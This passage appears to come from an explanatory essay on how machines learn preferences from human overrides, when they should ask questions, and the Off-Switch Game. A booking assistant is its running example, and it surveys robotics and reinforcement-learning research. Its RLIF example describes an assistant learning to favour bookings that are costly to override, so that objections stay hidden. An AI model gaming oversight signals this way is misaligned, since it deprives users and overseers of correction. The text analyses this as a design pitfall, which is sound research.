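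Schwager and colleagues also cite earlier research with the same driving system in which people intervened consistently in a few particular curves but not in similar ones. They might have had a different preference for each curve. They might also have found it easier to intervene where there was no car behind them, or have been paying more attention there. The adaptive system doesn't need to distinguish between these explanations, because it changes the speed only where someone intervened and doesn't use a lack of intervention at one curve as evidence about another.

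A high cost also hides smaller objections. Suppose the traveller's gaps are spread evenly between €0 and €40, and she compares them without error to a €20 cost. She corrects only the gaps above €20, which average €30, while all her gaps together average €20. Judged by her corrections alone, she appears to object less often and more strongly than she does.

The same problem arises between people who share an assistant. Suppose half the clients want late flights and can change bookings for free, while the other half want early flights and pay €20 for a change. If the right flight is worth €10 more to each client than the wrong one, the first group overrides 84% of its wrong bookings and the second 16%. A developer who treats overrides as votes on the default would count about five votes from the first group for every one from the second. Collecting more overrides under the same conditions will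 not correct the imbalance.

### Learning without an estimate of the cost

Several methods for training robots learn from interventions without estimating what they cost. They differ most in how they treat silence.

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method used on the one-tenth-scale car, treats the absence of intervention as approval. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning from Interventions* that the first version of EIL learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control. The assumption suits that task fairly well, because a collision is much worse than the effort of taking the wheel and the expert was there to watch. For the traveller with the €20 cost, the same rule would label 84 of every 100 unwanted early flights as good.

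RLIF, a 2023 method, gives a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It doesn't label steps without a takeover as good, but because 0 is the highest reward available, it trains the machine to act so that people don't intervene. Luo and colleagues found in the walking task that RLIF depends on people stepping in when the machine's behaviour is poor. Differences in override cost can stop interventions from tracking poor behaviour.

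Suppose an assistant can book one of two flights for a traveller. The 6:10 flight is €10 worse than her own choice and free to change. The 5:00 flight is €30 worse, non-refundable, and costs €50 to change. She overrides the first booking 84% of the time and the second 2.3% of the time. Under RLIF's rule the average rewards are −0.84 and −0.02, so the assistant learns to book the 5:00 flight, which she overrides less often because it is expensive to change. This is a calculation from the rule, not a reported result, but it shows why a developer should not reward a low override rate when the assistant's choices affect how much an override costs.

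A more recent method records preferences only when the supervisor intervenes and draws no conclusion when she doesn't. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the system predicts where a car will go over the next ten steps, about one second, and draws the path on the supervisor's screen. If she sees a crash coming, she takes over. The system then records that she prefers her action to the car's, both in the current situation and in each of the next few the car would have reached. One intervention can therefore teach the car about dangerous situations it never encountered.

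L is the number of future situations that receive this label. If L is small, the training data miss many of the risky situations the car will meet, but a large L makes the label unreliable, because steering gently left may be right now and wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the human one, with a term for each of these errors. In their driving simulator, an L of 4 worked best.

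With a human supervisor and 10,000 training steps, the method drove successfully in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for the next best method and 1% for EIL. The supervisor controlled the car for 29% of the steps, compared with 69% under EIL. All the tests were in simulation, and the method assumes the supervisor knows the right action and carries it out accurately.

| Method | What an override teaches | What silence teaches | Likely error if overriding costs more than the designer assumed |
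|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | The steps just before it were bad | The behaviour was good enough | Labels tolerated mistakes as good |
| RLIF | The step just before it was bad | The behaviour earned the best possible reward | Favours choices that are costly to override |
| Predictive Preference Learning | The person's action was better, now and in the next few predicted situations | Nothing | Learns nothing about tolerated mistakes |

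For a booking assistant, ignoring silence is the safest of the three treatments, since the assistant can't mistake the traveller's reluctance to pay a change fee for approval. But it also discards useful information, because an unchanged booking is some evidence that she approves when changes are free and she has read the booking. If she never overrides the assistant, it keeps its original policy, however poor that is.

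### Late corrections and mistaken ones

A high cost can delay an override as well as prevent it. Zhu and colleagues model a supervisor who adds up a machine's recent errors and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher for a supervisor who is distracted or has come to trust the machine. It corresponds to c, but applies to accumulated errors instead of a single action.

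The researchers found that AI learners learned less from late interventions. Using a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert, they trained HG-DAgger, the method that copies corrections, on datasets of equal size but with different intervention delays. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays. They give the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path. If the expert takes over just before the vehicle hits a tree, the vehicle learns how to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

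Delay is especially harmful to a method that treats silence as approval, because the method counts mistakes made before a late intervention as approved. On a simulated highway with human supervisors, cars trained with EIL travelled an average of 130 distance units, and every test run ended in a crash or another serious violation, such as leaving the road. Cars trained with HG-DAgger averaged 510 units, and 85% of their runs ended that way. Zhu and colleagues attribute EIL's result to the method rating states without interventions too highly. However, EIL performed about as well as HG-DAgger on their roundabout and intersection tasks, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

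In their own method, supervisors rate how late each intervention was, from 1 for a response to a minor mistake to 4 for one that came too late. The method then ranks a stretch of driving that provoked a takeover below one that didn't only if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch with the takeover.

The same reasoning would work for bookings. If the traveller changed one booking at a cost of €20 and kept another that she could have changed for €10, she probably disliked the first more. If she instead changed one for €10 and kept another that would have cost €20 to change, the assistant can't tell which she disliked more. On the highway, this method covered 928 units of distance, and 34% of runs ended in a crash or other violation.

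An override can also be a mistake. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Whole takeovers did somewhat better, though 30.1% still left the robot further from its goal than when they began. The scores come from a policy that the study trained separately, which may undervalue sound strategies that differ from its own. Even so, an override shows that the person believed the gap was larger than the cost of intervening, and that belief can be wrong.

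How much this matters depends on what the machine is learning. A robot's attempt to insert a peg can be judged by an external standard, and a clumsy correction fails it. The traveller's preference for late or early flights is her own, so her correction can't be wrong about that in the same way. She can still get the facts wrong, for example by switching to the 9:40 without noticing its four-hour layover.

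Teegavarapu and colleagues respond with Q-OIL, which treats a correction as a suggestion to explore. It gives the robot a small bonus for the actions people took during a takeover, while the reward for completing the task determines what it ultimately learns. The method keeps the bonus from raising the estimated value of the steps before the takeover. Otherwise, the robot would learn to value getting stuck, because getting stuck leads to a rescue that earns the bonus.

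When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL outperformed the other methods tested, and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted number of steps. In its own earlier tests on a real robot, RLIF reached a 100% success rate at inserting a peg after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. The two studies differ in their tasks, supervisors and training budgets, so comparing them doesn't establish when RLIF works. Q-OIL is also limited as a model for the booking assistant because it relies on a separate signal of success, and no such signal exists for whether a flight suits someone.

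### Separating the gap from the cost

Varying the cost c at random is one way to separate it from G. If the traveller's €20 cost is entirely a fee, the assistant can waive it on a random tenth of trips and tell her beforehand. On those trips she overrides 84% of early flights, which shows that she dislikes them. Averaged over all trips, the waivers cost whoever covers the fee for her about €1.70 per booking. The assistant has to choose the trips at random because, if it waived the fee only when it expected a complaint, the sample would overstate how often she objects.

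Waiving the fee doesn't remove the effort of overriding, though. Suppose the €20 consists of a €5 fee and €15 worth of form-filling. Waiving the fee raises her override rate from 16% to 31%. The assistant can work out from that change how strongly she responds to money, but it can learn only that the gap minus the effort is −€5. If it overlooks the effort, it again concludes that she prefers its bookings.

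Changing the default instead of the price can solve this. Suppose the assistant books the 6:10 on half of her trips, chosen at random, and the 9:40 on the rest. She overrides the 6:10 at a rate of Φ(G − c), which is 16%, and the 9:40 at a rate of Φ(−G − c), which is 0.13%. These rates give G − c = −1 and −G − c = −3, so G = 1 and c = 2. An exact estimate would take a long record, because she changes only about one 9:40 flight in 740. But the assistant needs far fewer trips to learn the sign of G. In 50 trips with each default, she would change about eight of the early flights and probably none of the late ones, which would suggest that she prefers the late ones. This works only if c is the same in both directions and she is equally likely to look at either booking.

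Another remedy is to review a random sample of the bookings she left alone. The assistant shows her the 6:10 and the 9:40 side by side and lets her choose either with one tap, and her employer counts the time as work. She would choose the 9:40 in about 16 of 20 reviews. A client who preferred the assistant's bookings would choose it in about three at most. The review has to include both bookings she never opened and bookings she opened and kept, because she may have objected to some in either group without changing them.

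A small sample can rule out widespread hidden objections, but not occasional ones. If 20 reviews turn up no objections, there could still be hidden objections to up to about 14% of the unchanged bookings, at 95% confidence. Reviews can also be careless, and a review after the trip will reflect how the trip went as well as what she wanted beforehand.

Zhu and colleagues tested something similar in driving. They added runs that nobody had supervised and automatically marked the ones that ended in a crash or other violation. On the highway, this increased the distance covered from 833 to 928 units and reduced the share of runs that ended badly from 50% to 34%. Failures are less obvious in flight booking, where an unwanted early flight looks like any other booking until someone asks the traveller.

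A developer could also estimate the cost separately for each person, using errors whose size is already known. Suppose the fare on a flight the traveller has booked drops by €15, and she can claim the difference by rebooking the same seat. Her gap is then €15, whatever her tastes. If she rebooks about half the time when she sees such a drop, her override cost must be about €15. The assistant can then use that figure to interpret what she does about departure times. The method fails if her employer keeps the saving, and it may take months to collect enough price drops for one person. Until then, the assistant could start from the average for similar clients and adjust.

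One figure per person may be too coarse, because people's thresholds change with their attention and trust. In the highway experiment, Zhu and colleagues told supervisors how tolerant to be and afterwards asked how late they had actually intervened. Training on the instructed level instead of the reported one cut the distance travelled from 928 to 706 units and raised the share of runs that ended badly from 34% to 58%. The researchers used only four levels because reporting took extra effort from the supervisors.

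### Adding what people say they want

The traveller could also tell the assistant that she prefers late flights. That one statement would settle the sign of G, which the assistant can't infer from any number of unchanged bookings while c is unknown. But people may describe their preferences badly, and it isn't obvious whether a machine should rely more on what they say or on what they choose.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared how well AI agents predicted people's choices from their past choices and from their written instructions. Each of the 267 participants in the United States chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a participant's past choices, and another, based on the same model, saw only the instructions. Participants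 then chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers counted how often each agent had predicted their choices. The agents' choices could determine participants' bonuses, which gave participants a reason to write useful instructions.

| What the agent knew about the participant | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Their written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from their 13 choices | 73% |
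| Their 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices were more informative than written instructions, but by only three percentage points. Two well-selected choices matched the instructions, while two easy ones, where almost everyone would choose the same lottery, brought the agent only to 68%. Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey these preferences. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty writing such instructions. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546.

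The better source also varied from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Among participants whose two agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the better one when they had to choose, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Letting the traveller decide whether her assistant should follow her instructions or her past behaviour may therefore not help much.

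Overriding an assistant takes more effort than accepting its decision, but choosing either lottery took the same effort, so c was zero and a choice revealed a preference directly. The experiment shows that choices between equally easy options can be more informative than instructions, but it doesn't show that overrides would be. An assistant that treated the traveller's 16% override rate as a direct measure of preference would be misled.

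Ellis and Huang also gave agents both kinds of information and examined the cases where the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries. The agent based on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. These percentages don't measure how often either agent was right. But a developer who supplies both kinds of information without saying how to weigh them leaves that decision to the model.

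A conflict between what a user says and how often she overrides can help reveal the cost of overriding. Suppose the traveller writes that she prefers to leave after nine, yet changes only 16% of her 6:10 flights. An assistant that assumes changes are free has to treat either her statement or her behaviour as a mistake. But if her statement is true, G is positive, and since G − c is −€10, overriding must cost her more than €10. Alternatively, she may change so few flights because she leaves many bookings unopened.

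## When a machine should pay to ask

A machine can also learn what someone wants by asking her. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label. If each answer costs k, the program also has to decide how many questions to ask. A question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in later decisions, called the value of information, is greater than k.

### One question about a hotel

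Suppose the assistant often books rooms for the traveller in the same city. Hotel A gives her 0.5 units of satisfaction on each trip. The assistant knows less about hotel B. With probability 0.4 it gives her 1 unit on every trip, and otherwise it gives her none.

The assistant's current estimate of B's average value is 0.4, below A's 0.5, so it books A. If the traveller tells it what B is like, it can book B if B is good and A if B is bad, for an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 a trip. One answer therefore adds 0.2 to the average value of each later trip. At k = 4, asking is worthwhile only if more than 20 trips follow.

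In general, with n trips to come, the machine should ask if

n × (V_informed − V_now) > k

V_now is the expected value of the option that looks best now. V_informed is the average value of the best option once the machine has the answer. If a question is worth asking, the machine should ask it early, because n shrinks with every trip.

The gain also depends on how unsure the assistant is:

| Probability that B is good | Gain per trip from an answer | Trips that must follow at k = 4 |
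|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | More than 800 |
| 10% | 0.05 | More than 80 |
| 40% | 0.2 | More than 20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | More than 16 |
| 90% | 0.05 | More than 80 |
| 99% | 0.005 | More than 800 |

When the assistant is nearly certain either way, an answer probably won't change its booking, so it has little reason to ask.

The traveller may have to stay at B before she can judge it. That trip is worth 0.4 on average instead of 0.5, which raises the total loss from asking to 4.1, and the assistant still needs 21 later trips to recover it. Booking B *without* asking loses the same 0.1, and the assistant learns nothing about B, even after ten stays, unless she complains or overrides a later booking. Unlike a gambler, who sees what a new slot machine pays, the assistant sees only a confirmed booking, which looks the same whether she slept well or badly.

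### Why the exact value is out of reach

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, normally assumes that the program observes every reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version in which the program picks an action and then decides whether to incur a fixed query cost (k in the notation used here) to observe the reward. The program tries to maximise total reward, including rewards it doesn't observe, minus total query costs.

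The hotel example was easy to solve because one answer settled the choice. Most answers are less conclusive. Suppose B belongs to a chain that is either good, pleasing her on 80% of stays, or bad, pleasing her on 20%, and there is a 20% chance that it is good. A pleasing stay is worth 1 and any other stay 0. One good report raises the chance that the chain is good to 50%, which raises B's expected value to 0.5, the same as A's. Since a single answer can't make B the better choice, a program that values one question at a time assigns no value to asking and never asks.

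Two answers have value because if both are good, which happens 16% of the time, B's expected value rises to 0.68, or 0.18 a trip more than A's. Averaged over all cases, the gain is about 0.029 a trip, or 2.9 over 100 further trips. At k = 1, asking once and then again only if the first report is good costs 1.32 on average, plus 0.18 for trying B the first time. The total of 1.50 is less than the expected gain, so the plan is worthwhile even though asking only once is not. Krueger and colleagues identify this as a general fault of greedy estimates, which make the program stop asking too soon because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best.

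To find the exact value, the program would have to consider every sequence of answers it might receive and what it would do after each. If each option either succeeds or fails, the number of possible states of knowledge over n rounds grows roughly as n raised to twice the number of options. For 100 rounds, that is on the order of 100 million states with two options and 10²⁴ with six.

The usual shortcuts for exploration don't help a program decide when to ask about a reward. A program that explores by optimism values an uncertain option as highly as the evidence allows, tries it, and lowers the estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. Thompson sampling draws one guess about the world at random, weighted by its probability, and acts as if the guess were true. In both cases, the program plans as though it already knew the rewards, so it has no reason to pay to see them. Programs that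 learn purely from experience have a similar problem, because an action with a question attached always earns k less than the same action without one.

Paying for answers also makes learning more expensive in the long run. Regret is the reward a learner gives up by not making the best choice from the start, plus, here, what it spends on questions. In the worst case, regret grows with the length of the task, n, as n^(1/2) when rewards are free to see and as n^(2/3) when they are not. A task a thousand times longer therefore multiplies regret by about 32 in the first case and 100 in the second. The rates differ because a learner needs many trials to tell nearly equal options apart. Each trial of the slightly worse option loses only that small difference in reward, but each answer costs k however small the difference is.

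### Rules of thumb and how they performed

Krueger and colleagues propose the mind-changing cost heuristic for choosing among a fixed set of options. The program estimates m̂, the number of answers in a row that it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. It also estimates R̂, the reward it would lose by committing to the current favourite for all remaining rounds. It asks if

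k × m̂ < α × R̂

where α is a setting that makes it more or less willing to ask. Once the condition fails, it stops asking for good.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with questions costing either 2 or 50, this rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it handled both costs better. Some of the other rules ignored the cost and sometimes did badly as a result. Varying α changed the results little.

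In tasks with several steps, a machine can also save questions by not asking about steps that will be the same whatever it decides. If the traveller takes the same train to the airport for every flight, how much she dislikes the train doesn't affect which flight to book, so the assistant shouldn't ask. A rule that estimates the value of information separately for each step did well in a test environment with many unavoidable steps. In a ten-step chain with a reward only at the end, it asked too often and did worse than rules that used simulation to choose the same number of questions to ask at every step. When questions were expensive, never asking did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues say these tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

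Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, illustrate the planning problem with a medical trial. Doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 for each additional patient, and after 200 patients the two treatments look almost the same. At some point, another evaluation isn't worth the money. Schulze and Evans adapted BAMCP, a method that plans by simulating many possible futures and would find the best policy if it could run without limit.

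In practice the program asked far too little, because of what Schulze and Evans call a vicious circle. In its simulations, the program acted more or less at random after getting an answer, so answers appeared useless. It therefore didn't ask, and the component that guided the simulations never improved, because it learned only from real answers. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, lets this component learn from simulated answers too, and runs several simulations before it rules out a question.

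They tested it on two options that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, with k at 0.5. With more than 15 rounds to play, BAMCP++ earned nearly as much as a player who already knew the better option but still paid for three questions. The original method did little better than choosing at random. At 15 rounds, however, asking was wrongly estimated to be worth less than not asking, even after 100,000 simulated futures.

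On larger problems, its main competitor was a simple rule called First-N, which asks about each action the first N times and never again. For the booking assistant, this might mean asking her about each new hotel after her first two stays there.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 random problems | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| A choice only at the last step, 30 attempts (maximum 30) | 27.4 | 25.6 | 25.7 |
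| A choice only at the first step, 50 attempts (maximum 50) | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

First-N won on the longest problem, where BAMCP++ had many more possible futures to search with the same number of simulations. The comparison somewhat favors First-N because Schulze and Evans chose N on problems where rewards varied about as much as in the tests, so one value of N suited every action. If the answers for some actions were much noisier than for others, any single N would be too small for those actions or needlessly large for the rest.

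### When paying doesn't guarantee an answer

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the machine can always get an answer at a cost. A monitored Markov decision process drops that assumption. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the chances of moving between states, and the rewards. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the machine observes each reward. The monitor also has states, such as whether a supervisor is at her desk or has gone home, and the machine's actions may change them, sometimes at a cost. When the supervisor leaves, the task and what she would approve of stay the same, but the machine no longer observes the rewards.

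Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The program can observe a coin's value only after pressing a button, and each press carries a penalty. An optimistic program starts with the same high estimate for both coins and takes the nearer one. It observes no reward that could correct the estimate, so it takes the small coin again on every later attempt. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by occasionally sending the program to whatever it has tried least, whether or not its estimates predict a gain.

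Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the machine does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have their program treat any reward it has never observed as the lowest possible. This alone would discourage exploration, so they set aside some episodes purely for observing. In those, the program earns a bonus for reaching situations whose reward it hasn't yet observed, and the bonus shrinks with each failed attempt. In all other episodes, it uses what it has learned so far and avoids situations whose reward it has never observed.

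The method beat the best earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first limit on how many steps such a program acts noticeably worse than the best cautious policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If the traveller answered one question in twenty, the limit would be twenty times as high as if she answered every one.

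Assuming the worst also has a drawback, because it rules out a hotel that no guest can ever report on, even if that hotel is the best in town.

Both methods keep separate counts for each situation, which is impossible when there are too many situations to list. A program can instead learn a reward model that predicts unseen rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for overwatering and 0.2 for wetting the floor.

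In one version, the robot could ask to see its reward at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. A robot with a reward model soon learned to water the plants correctly and stopped asking. A robot that recorded every unseen reward as zero kept asking at every step, probably because watering appeared to earn nothing when it didn't ask. In another version, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. It still watered the plants correctly on both sides, but no method could guarantee this without assuming that the two halves were alike.

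The same generalisation failed when the researchers put cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never observed. It watered cacti about as often as the ordinary plants beside them, even though its input distinguished the two.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The robot then drew ten at a time and chose its actions to do well under the most pessimistic one or five. With the plain reward model, the robot had watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times an episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robots cut that to about a fifth and watered ordinary plants slightly more than before.

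This test was easier than the one the robot had failed because the monitored half now also contained cacti, so the robot had already seen that water harms some plants. If the training data contains only plants that benefit from water, 500 models may all predict that water helps every plant.

### Watching for trouble or waiting for a call

Under a human-gated method such as HG-DAgger, the person has to watch the whole time, which costs m even when nothing goes wrong. A machine-gated method frees her for other work and interrupts her only when the software detects that it needs help, at a cost of k per interruption. The method depends on how well the software detects this.

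Much of k comes from the interruption itself. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor who has to stop what she is doing, walk over to a robot and work out what is going on. Let L be the time one switch takes, measured in robot actions, with a switch at the start of each intervention and another at the end. Ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4L + 20. At L = 5, the totals are 120 and 40 for the same amount of steering.

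LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help when the predicted difference between the robot's next action and the person's exceeds a threshold. SafeDAgger returns control to the robot as soon as the predicted difference falls below that threshold, so control can pass back and forth repeatedly. LazyDAgger uses a lower threshold for returning control than for requesting help. While the person is in control, it also uses the actual difference between her action and the one the robot would have taken, instead of the predicted difference.

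In three simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained program as the supervisor, LazyDAgger cut the number of switches by 79%, 56% and 46%. It didn't always reduce the supervisor's total burden, because the interventions were longer. In one task it was less work however long a switch took, but in the other two it was less work only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in one and 7.6 in the other.

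Hoque and colleagues then tested each method ten times on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person on call. SafeDAgger succeeded twice, with a total of 53 switches and 34 human actions. LazyDAgger succeeded eight times, with 21 switches and 43 human actions. If a switch takes as much work as L human actions, the total burden was 53L + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21L + 43 for LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger was less work as long as L was above about 0.28. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't ask for help even though the person would have acted very differently.

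The booking assistant could make the same calculation. Sending five questions in one message interrupts the traveller once, instead of five times over a working day. The benefit is smaller if a fare rises while the assistant waits to collect all five.

### A budget for interruptions

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, start from how often a person is willing to help. They write the burden as

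B = C(L + I)

where C is the number of times control passes to the person and I is the average number of actions she takes each time. L here covers both switches, so it is twice the L of the previous example. When L is large compared with I, limiting C limits the burden.

The robot asks for help if its situation fails either of two tests. The novelty test uses several copies of the robot's policy, each trained on a different random sample of the human demonstrations. If the copies propose very different actions, the situation is unlike those the person has demonstrated. The risk test estimates the chance that the robot will fail to reach its goal from its current situation. It catches familiar but delicate moments, such as threading a ring over a cylinder, when the copies may agree but the robot may still fail. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the person's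 and the risk is below the median risk of the situations it has met.

The person sets a budget, such as help on 1% of time steps. The software sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations the robot has met so far score above it. Since either test can trigger a request, the total may exceed the budget. In a simulated ring-threading task, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

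With a budget of 1%, a system ranks situations and asks about the top 1%, even if none of them is worth interrupting someone for, and skips the next 1% even if all of them are. A developer who knows k can instead have the system ask whenever the value of information exceeds k. But few people can say how large k is for them, and it is probably easier to say how many interruptions they will tolerate.

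After training on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Removing either test reduced its successes to 49. Some of its advantage over HG-DAgger may come from extra examples, since it used 43.6 human actions per successful training attempt, compared with 20.3 for HG-DAgger. It interrupted the person 0.88 times per attempt, compared with 1.49 for HG-DAgger, so by the formula it burdens the person less only if handing control over and back takes longer than about 38 actions.

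The formula leaves out monitoring, though. Under HG-DAgger, the person also had to watch the robot make about 97 moves of its own. If watching a move takes even a quarter of the effort of making one, the monitoring is enough to cancel the difference.

Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. Under the three machine-gated methods, they played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed help. Under HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched the robots throughout.

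| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs found in the game | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs of cards. Participants who gave the robots their full attention got no better results from them than participants who played cards while using LazyDAgger. Watching three robots is hard, so the result may favour machine gating more than a test with one robot would. All ten participants also had the same clear goal, and the software could check whether a ring was on its cylinder.

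### Asking after repeated failure

A language-model agent can use its own failures as a signal to ask for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this in the video game Minecraft, where an agent may lack information such as that mining stone requires a pickaxe, or that the best way to find stone is to dig down. Without help, the baseline agent completed every simple task but only 10% of the difficult ones.

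Their agent counts a step of its plan as failed when the step runs past a time limit, then corrects the plan and tries again. The researchers set it to ask a human expert only after more than three consecutive failures. An expert's advice often omits details the agent needs, so a separate language model conducts the conversation, asks follow-up questions and turns the replies into a plan. The researchers trained this model on general question answering and gave it no facts about Minecraft.

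Wang and colleagues report that success rates rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on the hardest. The threshold sets how much of the expert's time the agent uses. If it is very high, the agent never asks and performs like the baseline. After comparing several values, they chose a threshold of three to balance success on complex tasks against unnecessary interruptions.

A calculation suggests why a threshold makes sense. Suppose another attempt costs f and succeeds with probability r, while asking costs k and always solves the problem. Trying once more before asking costs f + (1 − r)k on average, which is less than the cost of asking immediately if f is less than rk. If an attempt costs €0.50 and an expert's answer costs €5, the agent should try again as long as its chance of success is above 10%. Each failure makes success on the next attempt less likely, so after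 a few failures, asking becomes cheaper.

The method needs failures that the software can detect, and an unwanted 6:10 flight would leave the failure count at zero.

### A machine that is sure and wrong

All these methods ask when the machine detects a reason for doubt, and a machine that is confident but mistaken about someone's preferences detects none. For example, after six early flights, the assistant that wrongly assumed changes were free put the odds that the traveller preferred its choices at about 790 to 1. By that estimate, learning the truth could save her at most €10 × 1/791, or about 1.3 cents a trip. A question would take two minutes of her time, at a cost of €1, so the assistant would not ask unless it expected to book about 80 more trips. In fact, the early flights were costing her €11.60 a trip, so the question would have paid for itself on the first one.

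A confident assistant can ask too rarely if its confidence is misplaced. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that hotel B is good at 1%, and 100 trips lie ahead. If B is good in 1% of such cases, an answer is worth 0.5 on average, and the assistant is right not to pay 4 for it. If B is good in 20% of such cases, an answer is worth 10, but the assistant still values it at 0.5 and doesn't ask, because it calculates the value of an answer from its mistaken probability.

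A novelty test based on disagreement doesn't reliably catch this, because several copies of a policy trained on the same misleading record can all give the same wrong answer. An assistant that has booked fifty early flights and treated her silence as approval would classify the fifty-first as familiar. The risk test doesn't help either, because it needs a goal that software can recognise.

The robot experiments contain related failures. The fabric-folding robot that didn't call for help had underestimated how far its actions were from what the person would do. The plant-watering robot applied a sound rule about plants to cacti. Neither experiment directly tests mistaken beliefs about a person's preferences, since the fabric had a correct final shape and the researchers had fixed the penalty for watering a cactus.

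A partial remedy is to make the assistant unsure about the cost of overriding as well as about her preferences. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that each change costs her €20 and a 95% probability that changes are free, and treats it as equally likely that she prefers its flights by €10 or dislikes them by €10. After the same six bookings, the probability that she dislikes them is about 5%, instead of 0.13%. More bookings with the same override rate won't reduce it further, because she would override equally often if she disliked the flights and changes cost €20 as if she liked them and changes were free. If she dislikes them, she is losing €11.60 a trip, so the answer is worth about 58 cents a trip to the assistant. It should pay €1 to ask if it expects at least two more trips.

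This works only for doubts that the developer thought to include. For other doubts, the assistant could sometimes ask however sure it is. If it asked on one trip in twenty, chosen at random, this would cost an average of five cents a trip. But it would book about 19 early flights before its first question, at a total loss of around €220, so it is better to ask more often at the start.

Kazemipour and colleagues schedule their observing episodes this way, so the number grows with the logarithm of the total. With natural logarithms, the assistant would ask about five questions in the first 100 trips and two more in the next 900. Their program looks for rewards it has never observed, so to copy it, the assistant would have to count only the traveller's direct answers as observations. If it also counted the bookings she left unchanged, it would treat her opinion of early flights as already observed.

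## When the machine may ask and the person may decline to look

A machine that learns alone should ask whenever an answer is likely to improve its later decisions by more than k. This rule assumes that the person will read the question and answer it. But she may approve without reading, and a machine that expects this has little reason to ask. Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, so it can describe the machine's choice to ask and the person's choice to read together.

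### Why an uncertain machine gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case. A robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The robot doesn't know U but has a probability for each possible value, and its only goal is to benefit her. It can take the action at once, without her being able to stop it. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, showing her the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

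Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a rational person who knows U, she allows the action when U is 10 and stops it when U is −30, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, 6 more than acting at once.

A rational person stops only those actions that would make her worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot whose goal is her benefit therefore never does worse by letting her decide, and does strictly better when it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm her. Her decision gives the robot free information, which can't hurt and helps if it might change the choice.

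The result depends on her decision being related to U. If lightning switched the robot off one time in five regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that is certain of U also gains nothing from waiting, because it would learn nothing new from her decision.

More doubt makes a robot more willing to defer, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified produced less value for the person. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

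### Adding the costs

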